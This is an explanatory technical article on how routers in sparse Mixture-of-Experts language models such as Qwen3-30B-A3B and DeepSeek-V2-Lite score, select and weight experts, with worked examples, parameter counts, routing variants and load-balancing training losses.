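# Routing in sparse Mixture-of-Experts language models: how top-k expert selection works and how it can be intercepted

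## What is a sparse Mixture-of-Experts model, and what does its router decide?

A sparse Mixture-of-Experts model is a neural network that has many alternative blocks of parameters (the learned numbers that determine what a network computes), called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. A small learned network called the router selects which experts run. Developers use this design because it lets them add parameters without a proportional increase in computation, and most large language models with downloadable weights now have it. Because the selection is explicit and happens at known places in the model's code, software can read or change which parameters are used to produce each word.

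### Inside one layer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer changes the hidden state in two steps.

Attention first mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state for "bank" is different after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. Then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. It maps the hidden state to a list of a different length, applies a simple nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the original length. The layer adds this output to the hidden state the block started from and passes the sum to the next layer.

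An ordinary, or dense, model has one feed-forward block per layer, and every token goes through it. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the Mixture-of-Experts layer as replacing that block with a set of expert sub-networks and a gating function (another name for the router). Attention is unchanged.

For each token, the router decides which experts run and how much each one's output counts. It computes one score per expert from the token's hidden state and selects the k experts with the highest scores, where k is a small number fixed when the model is designed. The layer runs only those k experts, multiplies each output by a weight from the router, and adds the results.

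### A choice for every token at every layer

An expert in a sparse Mixture-of-Experts model is one feed-forward block in one layer. It only turns a hidden state into another list of numbers of the same length. It can't read a question or write an answer, so the model is not a panel of specialist models with a router that forwards each question to the right one. Experts in different layers are unrelated even if they have the same number, such as expert 17 in layer 3 and expert 17 in layer 4.

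The router's input is the hidden state of one token at one layer, not the whole question. That state contains no topic label or user name, although attention may have carried in traces of anything earlier in the text. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that two tokens in the same sentence can take different routes, and that the same word can take different routes in different contexts. They also warn against thinking of experts as predefined modules such as "the code expert", since any roles experts have emerge from training. Researchers disagree about how closely those roles match subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, contrast reports of experts that prefer certain domains with analyses that attribute routing mostly to token identity or syntax.

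In a model with 48 MoE layers that selects 8 experts per token in each layer, a 20-token question with a 200-token answer involves roughly 10,500 router decisions and 84,000 expert runs.

Every layer has its own router with its own weights. In that sense, these decisions are independent for each token and layer, as *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026), a study that recorded router scores for Hebrew and English text, describes them. But each router's input depends on what earlier layers did. The hidden state that reaches layer 20 already contains the outputs of the experts that ran in layers 1 to 19, so a different choice early on can lead to different choices later.

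It also follows that the experts a token will need at a layer can't be known until the model has run up to that layer. ElKady and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter multimodal model on four GPUs. They tested five configurations of the standard tools for splitting a model's training across devices, and all five failed. They blame routing for every failure, which seems too strong, because two were crashes that look like ordinary software incompatibilities. But in one of the others, the tool had to gather all 128 experts of a layer before routing could proceed, which brought back the memory load that splitting was meant to avoid.

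### Two example models

Qwen3-30B-A3B, released by Alibaba's Qwen team in April 2025, is an open-weight example. The "30B" and "A3B" in its name mean that it has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and each layer's router selects 8 experts per token. Unlike the Qwen team's previous Mixture-of-Experts models, it has no shared experts, which run for every token without being selected.

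DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2024 as a small model for researchers, does have shared experts. According to DeepSeek's description, reproduced in PaddleNLP's *DeepSeek-V2-Lite* page, the model has 27 layers. The first has an ordinary feed-forward block. Each of the other 26 has 64 routed experts, of which the router selects 6, plus 2 shared experts that run for every token. Both models therefore run eight experts per token in each Mixture-of-Experts layer, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router selects only six of them.

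Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) worked on both models and give the expert sizes in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*. The hidden state has 2,048 entries in both models. A Qwen expert has an internal width of 768, which *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also lists, and a DeepSeek expert has a width of 1,408. Every expert has three weight matrices. Two of them each map the hidden state to the internal width. The expert passes one result through a nonlinear function and multiplies it, entry by entry, by the other. The third matrix maps the product back to 2,048 entries.

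### Where the parameters are

The experts that the router chooses among hold about 95% of the Qwen model's parameters. With these dimensions, each expert has 3 × 2,048 × 768 = 4,718,592 parameters, or 4.72 million, so 128 experts in each of 48 layers have 29.0 billion. The Qwen model card on Hugging Face lists 30.5 billion parameters in total. The eight experts selected in each layer add up to 1.81 billion parameters across the model, a little over half of the 3.3 billion that the card counts as active.

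A DeepSeek expert is nearly twice as large, with 3 × 2,048 × 1,408 = 8,650,752 parameters. The 64 routed experts in each of 26 layers hold 14.4 billion of the model's 15.7 billion parameters, and the six selected in each layer account for 1.35 billion of the 2.4 billion active parameters.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Layers (with routed experts) | 48 (48) | 27 (26) |
| Hidden state size | 2,048 | 2,048 |
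| Routed experts per layer | 128 | 64 |
| Selected per token | 8 | 6 |
| Shared experts per layer | 0 | 2 |
| Width of one expert | 768 | 1,408 |
| Parameters in one expert | 4.72M | 8.65M |
| All routed experts | 29.0B | 14.4B |
| Selected experts, all layers | 1.81B | 1.35B |
| Shared experts, all layers | none | 0.45B |
| All routers | 12.6M | 3.4M |
| Whole model | 30.5B | 15.7B |
| Active per token, as published | 3.3B | 2.4B |

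A rule of thumb ties these rows together. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives an estimate of the active parameters, A, which amounts to

$$A \approx D + S + R \times \frac{k}{N}$$

where D is the dense part (everything outside the experts), S counts the parameters of the shared experts, R counts those of all the routed experts, and N is the number of routed experts in a layer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B the dense part is 1.5 billion: about 0.6 billion in the tables that convert between tokens and hidden states, going by the model card, and about 0.9 billion that is mostly attention. Adding 8/128 of 29.0 billion gives 3.3 billion, which matches the published number. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite the same sum comes to about 2.7 billion against a published 2.4. Li cautions that the formula is approximate, partly because developers count embeddings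 differently, and that is probably the explanation here.

People describe a model's sparsity by either the fraction of experts or the fraction of parameters that run for each token, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against confusing the two. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts (6.25%) but about 10% of its parameters, because attention runs for every token regardless of routing. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs 9.4% of its routed experts and about 15% of its parameters. The router controls only the routed experts, so even if software blocked all of them in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1.5 billion parameters would still run.

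Each expert is small, but the experts selected for a token are together about as large as an ordinary feed-forward block. Kim and colleagues note that dense models usually have blocks three to five times as wide as the hidden state. Eight Qwen experts have a combined width of 6,144, three times the hidden state's 2,048, and six DeepSeek experts are together 4.1 times as wide as the hidden state. Using only a few experts per token saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and so all of them must stay loaded. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that the Qwen3 Mixture-of-Experts base models perform about as well as the dense ones while using a fifth as many active parameters.

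The routers hold very few of the model's parameters. A Qwen router is a single matrix of 2,048 × 128 = 262,144 parameters, about one eighteenth of one expert. All 48 routers total 12.6 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. Yet in every layer, the router's 128 scores per token determine which 38 million of the 604 million expert parameters that token will use, so anyone who wants to control which parameters run has few numbers to work with.

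### How many different choices there are

The order of the selected experts makes no difference, so a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts has 1,429,702,652,400 possible outcomes (about 1.43 trillion). DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects 6 of 64, which gives 74,974,368. Mixtral, an early open-weight model, selects 2 of 8 large experts, which gives only 28.

A token's expert path is the sequence of expert sets it passes through across all the layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more than 10^583 possible paths, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has more than 10^204. These counts are upper limits, and a trained router heavily favours some experts and combinations. The counts don't measure how many paths occur in practice or how much the output would change between similar paths. But there are too many possible paths to review one by one, so a rule about routing has to refer to individual experts or groups of experts.

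### Origin and present use

Li traces the mixture-of-experts idea to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues proposed a gating network that weighs the outputs of several local experts. In that version all the experts usually ran on every input, so doubling the number of experts roughly doubled the computation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues introduced a router that selected only the top k experts to run, so computation no longer grew in proportion to the number of experts. Google's GShard then used such layers, with two experts per token, in a transformer with more than 600 billion parameters. Mixtral brought the design to open-weight chat models, and DeepSeekMoE, the direct predecessor of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, split the large experts into many small ones and added the shared expert.

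*LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of model descriptions maintained by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, is a good source on how common the design is today. On 5 September 2026 it listed 102 models, 66 of which also appeared in his separate table of sparse models, *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. Of the other 36, only Grok 2.5 had more than 35 billion parameters. By 1 December the table had grown to 94 entries, 74 of them dated 2026. The gallery is one person's selection, and it doesn't show how closed models are built. Kim and colleagues call Mixture-of-Experts the dominant architecture for the most capable models, but the model families they cite for this also have open weights.

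The two example models are small and not especially sparse compared with this year's releases. In Raschka's table, the share of parameters that are active ranges from 2.9% to 20.8%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 10%, is the 75th sparsest of 94 models. The largest model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion. Newer models also have more experts. *What Broke & Why* reports that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 512 per layer, selects 10, and brings back one shared expert. Developers still build models of almost exactly the Qwen example's size, such as Datology XL, from November 2026, which has 30.4 billion parameters and activates 3.26 billion.

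## How does the router pick experts and combine their outputs?

The router's matrix is the only learned part of choosing and weighting experts. The rest is fixed arithmetic, simple enough to do by hand for a small example.

### From the hidden state to a score for each expert

Let x be the hidden state of one token after the attention step. The layer makes a rescaled copy, h, whose entries have a standard average size, and passes that copy to the router and the experts. Papers often leave this normalisation out of their formulas, as does *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced the design that DeepSeek-V2-Lite follows. The router multiplies h by its matrix W:

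$$r = Wh$$

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, W has 128 rows, one per expert, and 2,048 columns, one per entry of h. The router computes the logit $r_i$, the raw score of expert i, by multiplying row i by h entry by entry and adding up the products. The logit tends to be high when h points in roughly the same direction as the row. *DeepSeekMoE* calls the row the expert's "centroid", which suggests a typical hidden state for that expert. The term is loose because the row is learned, not computed as an average.

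Scoring all 128 experts takes 262,144 multiplications per token, less than 1% of what the eight selected experts then need. So it is practical for the router to score every expert, even though running them all would take too much computation.

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

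where N is the number of routed experts in the layer. A higher logit always gives a higher p, so softmax never changes the ranking. The results look like probabilities, but there is no random draw, and the highest scores always win.

Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE* documentation contradicts itself about the values the model returns as "router_logits", describing them as both raw and "post-softmax". Programmers who read these values from a running model should check whether softmax has already been applied.

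### Selecting experts and setting their weights

Let S be the set of experts that top-k selection keeps. Each expert in S gets a gate weight, the number by which the layer multiplies its output. The simplest choice is to use the softmax score itself:

$$g_i = p_i \quad \text{for } i \text{ in } S$$

These weights add up to less than one, because the experts outside S also have a share of the total. Renormalisation removes the shortfall by dividing each selected score by the sum of the selected scores:

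$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \text{ in } S$$

For example, in a layer with six routed experts and k = 2, a token might have the logits 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials add up to 15.715. Expert 1 has $e^{2.0} = 7.389$, so its softmax score is 7.389 / 15.715 = 0.470. The table gives the rest.

| Expert | Logit | Softmax score | Selected | Weight without renormalisation | Weight with renormalisation |
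|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.470 | yes | 0.470 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.285 | yes | 0.285 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.105 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.078 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.039 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.0 | 0.023 | no | 0 | 0 |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores, which add up to 0.755. Dividing each score by 0.755 gives weights of 0.622 and 0.378. This renormalisation makes both weights about 32% larger but leaves their ratio at 1.65, so it scales the combined output without changing the experts' relative contributions.

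With renormalisation, the softmax over all six experts turns out to be unnecessary. Write Z for the sum of all N exponentials. Then

$$\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}/Z}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}/Z} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

Z cancels, leaving a softmax over only the selected logits. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so a program can pick the top k first and apply softmax to just those. In the example, 7.389 / (7.389 + 4.482) is again 0.622.

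This identity means that in a model that renormalises, the logits of unselected experts have no effect on the output after selection. Without renormalisation, these logits still contribute to Z, so if one rises without reaching the top k, every selected expert's weight falls a little.

### Running the experts and adding up

No expert has run up to this point. The choice depends on h alone, so the layer doesn't compare the experts' outputs before it picks a winner. Only now does it run the selected experts, along with any shared ones. The hidden state that it passes on is

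$$y = x + \sum_{j=1}^{N_s} F_j(h) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i$ is routed expert i, $F_j$ is shared expert j, and $N_s$ is the number of shared experts. The added x is the residual connection, which carries the old hidden state forward so the experts only compute a change to it.

To continue the example, suppose the hidden state has two entries, x = (1, 1), and there are no shared experts. Expert 1 outputs (2, −1) and expert 2 outputs (0, 4). With renormalisation, the weighted sum is 0.622 × (2, −1) + 0.378 × (0, 4) = (1.245, 0.888), and the layer passes on (2.245, 1.888). Without renormalisation, the weighted sum is (0.940, 0.671) and the layer passes on (1.940, 1.671).

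The whole procedure for one token at one layer fits in a few lines:

```
h = normalise(x)
r = W @ h                              # one logit per routed expert
p = softmax(r)
S = indices of the k largest p
g = p[S]
if norm_topk_prob:
    g = g / sum(g)                     # renormalisation
y = x
for i in S:
    y = y + g[i] * expert[i](h)
for F in shared_experts:
    y = y + F(h)                       # no gate weight
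return y
```

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the shared experts' outputs are added at full weight, while the weights of the six routed experts sum to less than one. *DeepSeekMoE* argues for shared experts because, without them, several routed experts may each learn the same common knowledge, which wastes parameters. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025), a statistical analysis of the design, offers theoretical support, finding that estimating a shared expert to a given accuracy takes less data than estimating a routed one.

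The practical evidence is weaker. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that its developers made by scaling down Qwen3-30B-A3B. They tried adding a shared expert, but it slowed the model and they measured no gain in quality. They tested this at total sizes of up to about 15 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to larger models. Selecting two experts per token instead of eight made the model respond about 1.5 times faster, but its quality was substantially worse.

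### Qwen3-30B-A3B renormalises and DeepSeek-V2-Lite does not

In both models' code, the setting norm_topk_prob turns renormalisation on or off. Documentation from Together AI, a company that hosts open models, lists it as true for Qwen3's Mixture-of-Experts models. It is also true in a Hugging Face configuration file for a derivative of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same 48 layers and 128 experts. The file has to include the setting because Hugging Face's code for this model family defaults to false. Without it, the model would still load and run, but its experts would contribute less than they did in training.

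The setting is false for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On Hugging Face, DeepSeek's configuration class for its V2 models has false as the default, and the configuration of a derivative with DeepSeek-V2-Lite's dimensions also has it as false, with softmax scores and plain top-k selection. The formulas in *DeepSeekMoE* match this setting, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists normalising the selected scores as a change from DeepSeek-V2.

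The renormalisation setting, which helps determine how much the experts' outputs count, is stored in a short configuration file rather than in the model's weights. EasyDeL, a software library with its own version of the DeepSeek-V2 router, reads this setting from that file, along with the number of experts to select and the selection method.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the eight gate weights always add up to one, so the combined output is a weighted average of eight expert outputs. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the sum of the six gate weights varies from token to token. It is close to one if six logits are far above the rest, and would be 6/64, or 0.094, if all 64 logits were equal. The routed experts therefore contribute less when the logits are close together, and the shared experts and the old hidden state make up more of the result.

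Together AI warns that softmax scores can be very small when a layer has many experts. That is probably why some models have another setting that multiplies all the gate weights by a fixed number. The number is 1.0 in the DeepSeek-V2-Lite derivative, which changes nothing, but 16 in the Hugging Face configuration of the much larger DeepSeek-V2.5.

### Why a tiny change can swap an expert

As long as the same experts stay selected, a small change in the logits makes a small change in the output, but one that swaps the experts ranked k and k + 1 can have a much larger effect. Suppose a Qwen router's eighth-highest logit is 1.5001 and its ninth-highest is 1.5000. If the ninth rises by 0.0002, the layer replaces one expert of 4.7 million parameters with another.

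The size of the jump is easy to work out. Call the two experts a and b. When their logits are practically equal, either of them would get the same gate weight g, and the other seven experts keep the weights they had. The output changes by

$$g \times \bigl(E_b(h) - E_a(h)\bigr)$$

The change in output when two experts swap at the selection boundary doesn't shrink as the gap between their logits shrinks, which makes the selection discontinuous. The renormalised weight g is at most 1/8 here, since it is the smallest of eight weights that add up to one, so a swap affects at most an eighth of the routed weight. How much that matters depends on how different the two experts are and on whether the changed hidden state leads to further swaps in later layers.

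Ordinary rounding can cause such swaps. Many programs store logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. Logits of 1.502 and 1.498 both become 1.5, and the choice between them then depends on how the program breaks ties. Adding the same products in a different order can also change the last digits of a logit. Two runs of the same model on the same text may therefore select slightly different sets of experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes low-level routines that give bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use, which would prevent this kind of mismatch.

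### Choosing groups of experts first

The larger DeepSeek models have so many experts that the developers spread them over several servers, or nodes. If a token's experts are on eight nodes, the system has to send the token's hidden state to all eight. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the links between nodes in DeepSeek's training cluster were less than a third as fast as the links within a node. The developers therefore limited each token to at most four nodes. Li describes an earlier version of this limit in DeepSeek-V2, which restricts how many devices a token can reach.

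The router applies the restriction before top-k selection. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts per layer, and its configuration class, in a copy hosted by MindSpore, divides them into eight groups of 32. For each token, the router scores the groups, keeps the best four, and selects eight experts from the 128 in those groups. DeepSeek-V2.5 keeps three groups.

A group's score is the sum of its two best experts' scores. In *Question about experts select*, on a discussion page for DeepSeek's code, waynebian asked why only two scores count and suggested adding all of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the number of scores to add as the number of selected experts divided by the number of permitted nodes, which is 8/4 = 2. If a token's eight experts come from four nodes, it uses two experts per node on average, so the two best scores are a reasonable estimate of what a node would contribute.

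An expert can have the highest score in the layer and still not run. Suppose there are two groups of experts, the router may use only one, and k = 2. The two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.1 in group A, and 0.6 and 0.5 in group B. The router picks group B because its two scores add up to 1.1, compared with 1.0 for group A, so the expert that scored 0.9 doesn't run.

In these models, masking experts before top-k is part of normal operation. DeepSeek-V3 makes half of the routed experts unavailable for every token at every MoE layer, for reasons unrelated to what the experts have learned. But the model was trained under this restriction, so its performance is weak evidence of how well a model would work with a mask added after training. DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses plain top-k selection without groups, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company dropped the limit on nodes and redesigned how it distributes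 the work.

### Sigmoid scores and selection bias

DeepSeek-V3 also changed the scores themselves. In place of softmax it uses the sigmoid function, which maps each logit to a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other experts:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r_i}}$$

The router then adds a number $b_i$, the selection bias, to each expert's score. Training adjusts these biases to keep the experts about equally busy. They affect which experts win, but the gate weights come from the original scores:

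$$S = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest } s_i + b_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}$$

If two experts score 0.60 and 0.58 for the last place, and only the second has a bias, of 0.05, the router selects the second because its total is 0.63. The layer still computes that expert's gate weight from 0.58. The bias affects whether an expert is selected, but not the score used to weight its output. In a softmax model without this separation, raising an expert's logit to get it selected also raises its weight.

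FlashInfer, a library of fast routines for running models, carries out the whole DeepSeek-V3 procedure in a single operation. The MoE Competition Docs' *DeepSeek MoE Routing Algorithm* page lays out the same steps in the same order. With DeepSeek-V3's settings filled in, they are:

```
s = sigmoid(W @ h)
c = s + b                              # for choosing only
group_score = sum of the two largest c in each group
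c = -infinity for experts outside the best 4 groups
S = indices of the 8 largest c
g = 2.5 * s[S] / sum(s[S])             # original scores, no bias
```

The factor of 2.5 is the fixed multiplier again, so DeepSeek-V3's gate weights add up to 2.5 after renormalisation.

In group-limited selection, setting the scores of experts outside the chosen groups to minus infinity ranks them below every eligible expert. An implementation on GitCode sets these scores to 0.0 instead, which works with softmax scores because they are always above zero. But a sigmoid score plus a negative bias can fall below zero, and an ineligible expert with a score of 0.0 would then outrank an eligible one.

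The choice of scoring function also changes the experts' weights. For the logits in the six-expert example, and with no bias, sigmoid scores select the same two experts but give them weights of 0.519 and 0.481, instead of the 0.622 and 0.378 that softmax gives. The sigmoid flattens out near 1, so two experts with high logits get almost equal weights. The equivalence with a softmax over the selected logits also no longer holds. Adding the same number to all the logits changes sigmoid weights but not softmax weights.

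*DeepSeek-V4* replaces the sigmoid with the square root of $\ln(1 + e^{r_i})$, which keeps growing as the logit grows. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026), a study of how to train very large models efficiently, lists this function for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and sigmoid scores for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has no selection bias, and newer models may copy this partly for compatibility. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes short test runs in which DeepSeek's bias method used the experts as evenly as the older method or slightly more so. The developers still kept Qwen's layout because every major open-source program for running models already supported it.

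In September 2026 DeepSeek extended the bias to a model that reads images as well as text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that image tokens and text tokens may favour different experts, so a single set of biases could hide an imbalance within either kind. The router therefore uses one set of biases for image tokens and another for text tokens. The gate weights still come from the original scores. The token's type now directly affects the selection, along with the hidden state, and the software knows the type because it knows where it inserted the image. A rule that chose biases by user or by request would have the same form, although DeepSeek uses the type labels only to balance the load.

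### Routing by a fixed table

A layer can also select experts without scoring them. In hash routing, a fixed function assigns each token in the model's vocabulary to certain experts before training starts. The function uses only the token's ID, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or loans.

*DeepSeek-V4* uses hash routing in the first three layers of both its models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 43 layers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 61. Earlier DeepSeek models started with ordinary feed-forward blocks, such as the one in DeepSeek-V2-Lite's first layer. Changing a logit or a selection bias can't change which experts run in a hash-routed layer. To block an expert there, software would have to change the table or intercept the lookup result.

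*DeepSeekMoE* compares hash routing with a learned router in small models trained on 100 billion tokens each. At the same computation per token, a dense model had a loss of 2.060 on a standard collection of text, a model with one hash-selected expert per token had 1.932, and a model with one expert selected by a learned router had 1.881. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better, so hash routing achieved about 70% of the learned router's improvement over the dense model. Most of the benefit in this test came from having more parameters, and a smaller part from choosing well among them. The two routed models had only 2 billion parameters each and selected one expert at a time, so the proportion could be quite different in current models.

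DeepSeek may have already stopped using hash routing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes all of that model's feed-forward layers as standard DeepSeekMoE and doesn't list hash routing among its settings.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring function | softmax | softmax | sigmoid | square root of ln(1 + e^r) |
| Selected / routed experts | 8 / 128 | 6 / 64 | 8 / 256 | 6 / 256 |
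| Groups kept before top-k | no groups | no groups | 4 of 8 | no limit |
| Selection bias | no | no | yes | yes |
| Renormalisation | yes | no | yes, then × 2.5 | yes |
| Hash-routed layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The selection can also come from an earlier version of the model. When training became unstable, DeepSeek's developers computed the router's choices in advance with parameters from some steps earlier, then ran the chosen experts with the current parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* calls this Anticipatory Routing and reports about 20% extra time while it is on. The layer works the same way wherever its list of expert numbers comes from.

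### Letting experts choose tokens

In all the methods so far, each token gets a fixed number of experts. Expert-choice routing instead gives each expert a fixed number of tokens. The router still computes a table of scores, with a row for each token and a column for each expert. It then picks the highest scores in each column, whereas top-k selection picks the highest in each row.

With 1,024 tokens and 128 experts, each expert could take the 64 tokens that score highest for it. Each token would then get an average of 128 × 64 / 1,024 = 8 experts, the same number as in Qwen3-30B-A3B. But a particular token might get twenty experts or none. A token with none passes through the layer on the residual connection alone, unless the layer has shared experts.

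*MoECodec* (2026), which describes an image-compression model, uses this method because it gives every expert the same amount of work without extra training pressure. The drawback for a language model is that a token's experts depend on which other tokens are competing for them. When the model writes text, the later tokens don't exist yet, so it can't repeat a selection that took the whole text into account. Image compression avoids this problem because the whole image is available from the start. The method also complicates access control, because one user's text can affect which experts another user's text gets if their tokens compete for the same experts.

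Under top-k selection, tokens don't compete in this way, but popular experts can be assigned more tokens than they can process. Some training systems respond by cancelling some of the selections afterwards, so an expert in the top k doesn't always run. *CIPHER-MoE* tests one such method, LocMoE, which discards a token's selected expert if the expert's normalised score is below a threshold. Of the four thresholds tried on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.005 to 0.03, 0.01 worked best overall. DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens during training or inference, according to its technical report, so every expert the router selects runs.

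## How is a router trained, and what does the training leave untested?

Training adjusts the router's matrix along with the rest of the model's parameters. The model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and its language-modelling loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training computes the gradient of this loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Top-k selection is a problem for this method because a slight change in a parameter either leaves the set of selected experts the same or changes it abruptly.

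### How the loss reaches the router

The router learns through the gate weights, which depend smoothly on the logits, so a small change in a selected expert's logit changes the loss. The selection itself contributes no gradient, because a tiny change in a logit nearly always leaves the same experts selected.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trained their router this way and thought it needed at least two experts per token. They applied the softmax after selecting the experts, so a single selected expert would always have had a weight of 1, whatever its logit. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, showed that one expert is enough if its weight comes from a softmax over all the experts, so that the weight still varies with the logit.

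For renormalised weights, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gradient for the logit of a selected expert j is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} = g_j\Bigl(a_j - \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, a_i\Bigr), \qquad a_i = \nabla_y L \cdot E_i(h)$$

where $a_i$ is the rate at which adding more of expert i's output would raise the loss. Training raises an expert's logit if its output was more helpful than the weighted average of the selected experts. For an unselected expert, the gradient is exactly zero. *Router Drift Control* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, derives both results and points out that an unselected expert can still learn from other tokens.

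In the earlier six-expert example, experts 1 and 2 ran with weights of 0.622 and 0.378 and had outputs of (2, −1) and (0, 4). Suppose the loss would fall by 1 for each unit added to the first entry of the layer's output. Then $a_1$ is −2, $a_2$ is 0, and their weighted average is −1.245. The gradient is 0.622 × (−2 + 1.245) = −0.470 for expert 1's logit and +0.470 for expert 2's, so training raises the first logit and lowers the second by the same amount. If expert 3 had run, it might have produced (10, 0), which would have lowered the loss much more. The gradient for its logit is still zero, because the layer never computed that output.

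DeepSeek-V2-Lite doesn't renormalise, so the logits of unselected experts do get a gradient, through the sum in the softmax. For an unselected expert i it works out as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = -\,p_i \sum_{j \in S} p_j\, a_j$$

The output of expert i doesn't appear here either. If the selected experts helped, all the other logits go down a little, including the logit of an expert that would have helped more.

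Training updates the router's matrix by multiplying each logit's gradient by the hidden state h. An expert's row therefore moves towards hidden states on which the expert did better than the others selected with it, and away from those on which it did worse. The expert's first matrices also change by multiples of these hidden states. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) predicts from this that a router row and its expert will come to point in related directions, which partly justifies calling the row a "centroid".

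### Collapse onto a few experts

Routers trained with only the language-modelling loss tend to send most tokens to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues describe this as self-reinforcing, because the favoured experts get more training, which makes them more useful, so the router selects them even more.

They measured the effect of collapse in a model with 256 experts, four of which ran per token. Without balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity was 39.8. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) With balancing, perplexity was about 35.6. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7, so collapse had cancelled the benefit of having eight times as many experts.

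*OLMoE* (2024), which documents the training of an open model with 64 experts per layer, reports the same problem in a modern transformer. In a test run without balancing, the first layer at first sent all its tokens to one expert and later sent some to a second. The other experts took up memory but processed almost no tokens.

As an early remedy, Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the logits before top-k, so that experts just below the cut sometimes ran and got some training. They also added loss terms for balance. *ST-MoE* (2022) later tested a simpler kind of noise, which multiplied the router's inputs by random factors between 0.99 and 1.01. Training became more stable, but the model was slightly worse, and its developers left the noise out.

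### The load-balancing loss

The usual remedy is a second loss, which training adds to the language-modelling loss. In the form that Fedus and colleagues gave it, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is expert i's share of all selections in a batch of tokens, and $P_i$ is its average softmax score over the same tokens. Perfect balance gives a value of 1. Fedus and colleagues multiplied this loss by 0.01 so that it wouldn't overwhelm the main loss.

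Suppose a layer has four experts, selects one per token, and sends 70% of the tokens to expert 1 and 10% to each of the others. The average scores $P_i$ are 0.4 for expert 1 and 0.2 for the rest. The balancing loss is then 4 × (0.7 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 1.36. The shares $f_i$ come from counting and have no useful gradient, so training treats them as constants and changes only the scores. A given decrease in $P_1$ reduces the loss seven times as much as the same decrease in $P_2$, so the loss pushes the busiest expert's scores down the most.

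The formula can fail to penalize imbalance. If all four average scores were 0.25, the loss would be exactly 1 even if 70% of the tokens still went to expert 1. Microsoft's *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) reports this problem in a model that selects one of 96 experts. In its lowest layer, the average scores became nearly uniform, but the most used expert received about three times an equal share of tokens and the least used received almost none. The developers worked around this by selecting up to eight experts in the first eight layers for most of the training, then reducing the number to one.

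Many developers add the router z-loss, which limits the size of the logits. *ST-MoE* defines it as the average over tokens of

$$\Bigl(\ln \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}\Bigr)^2$$

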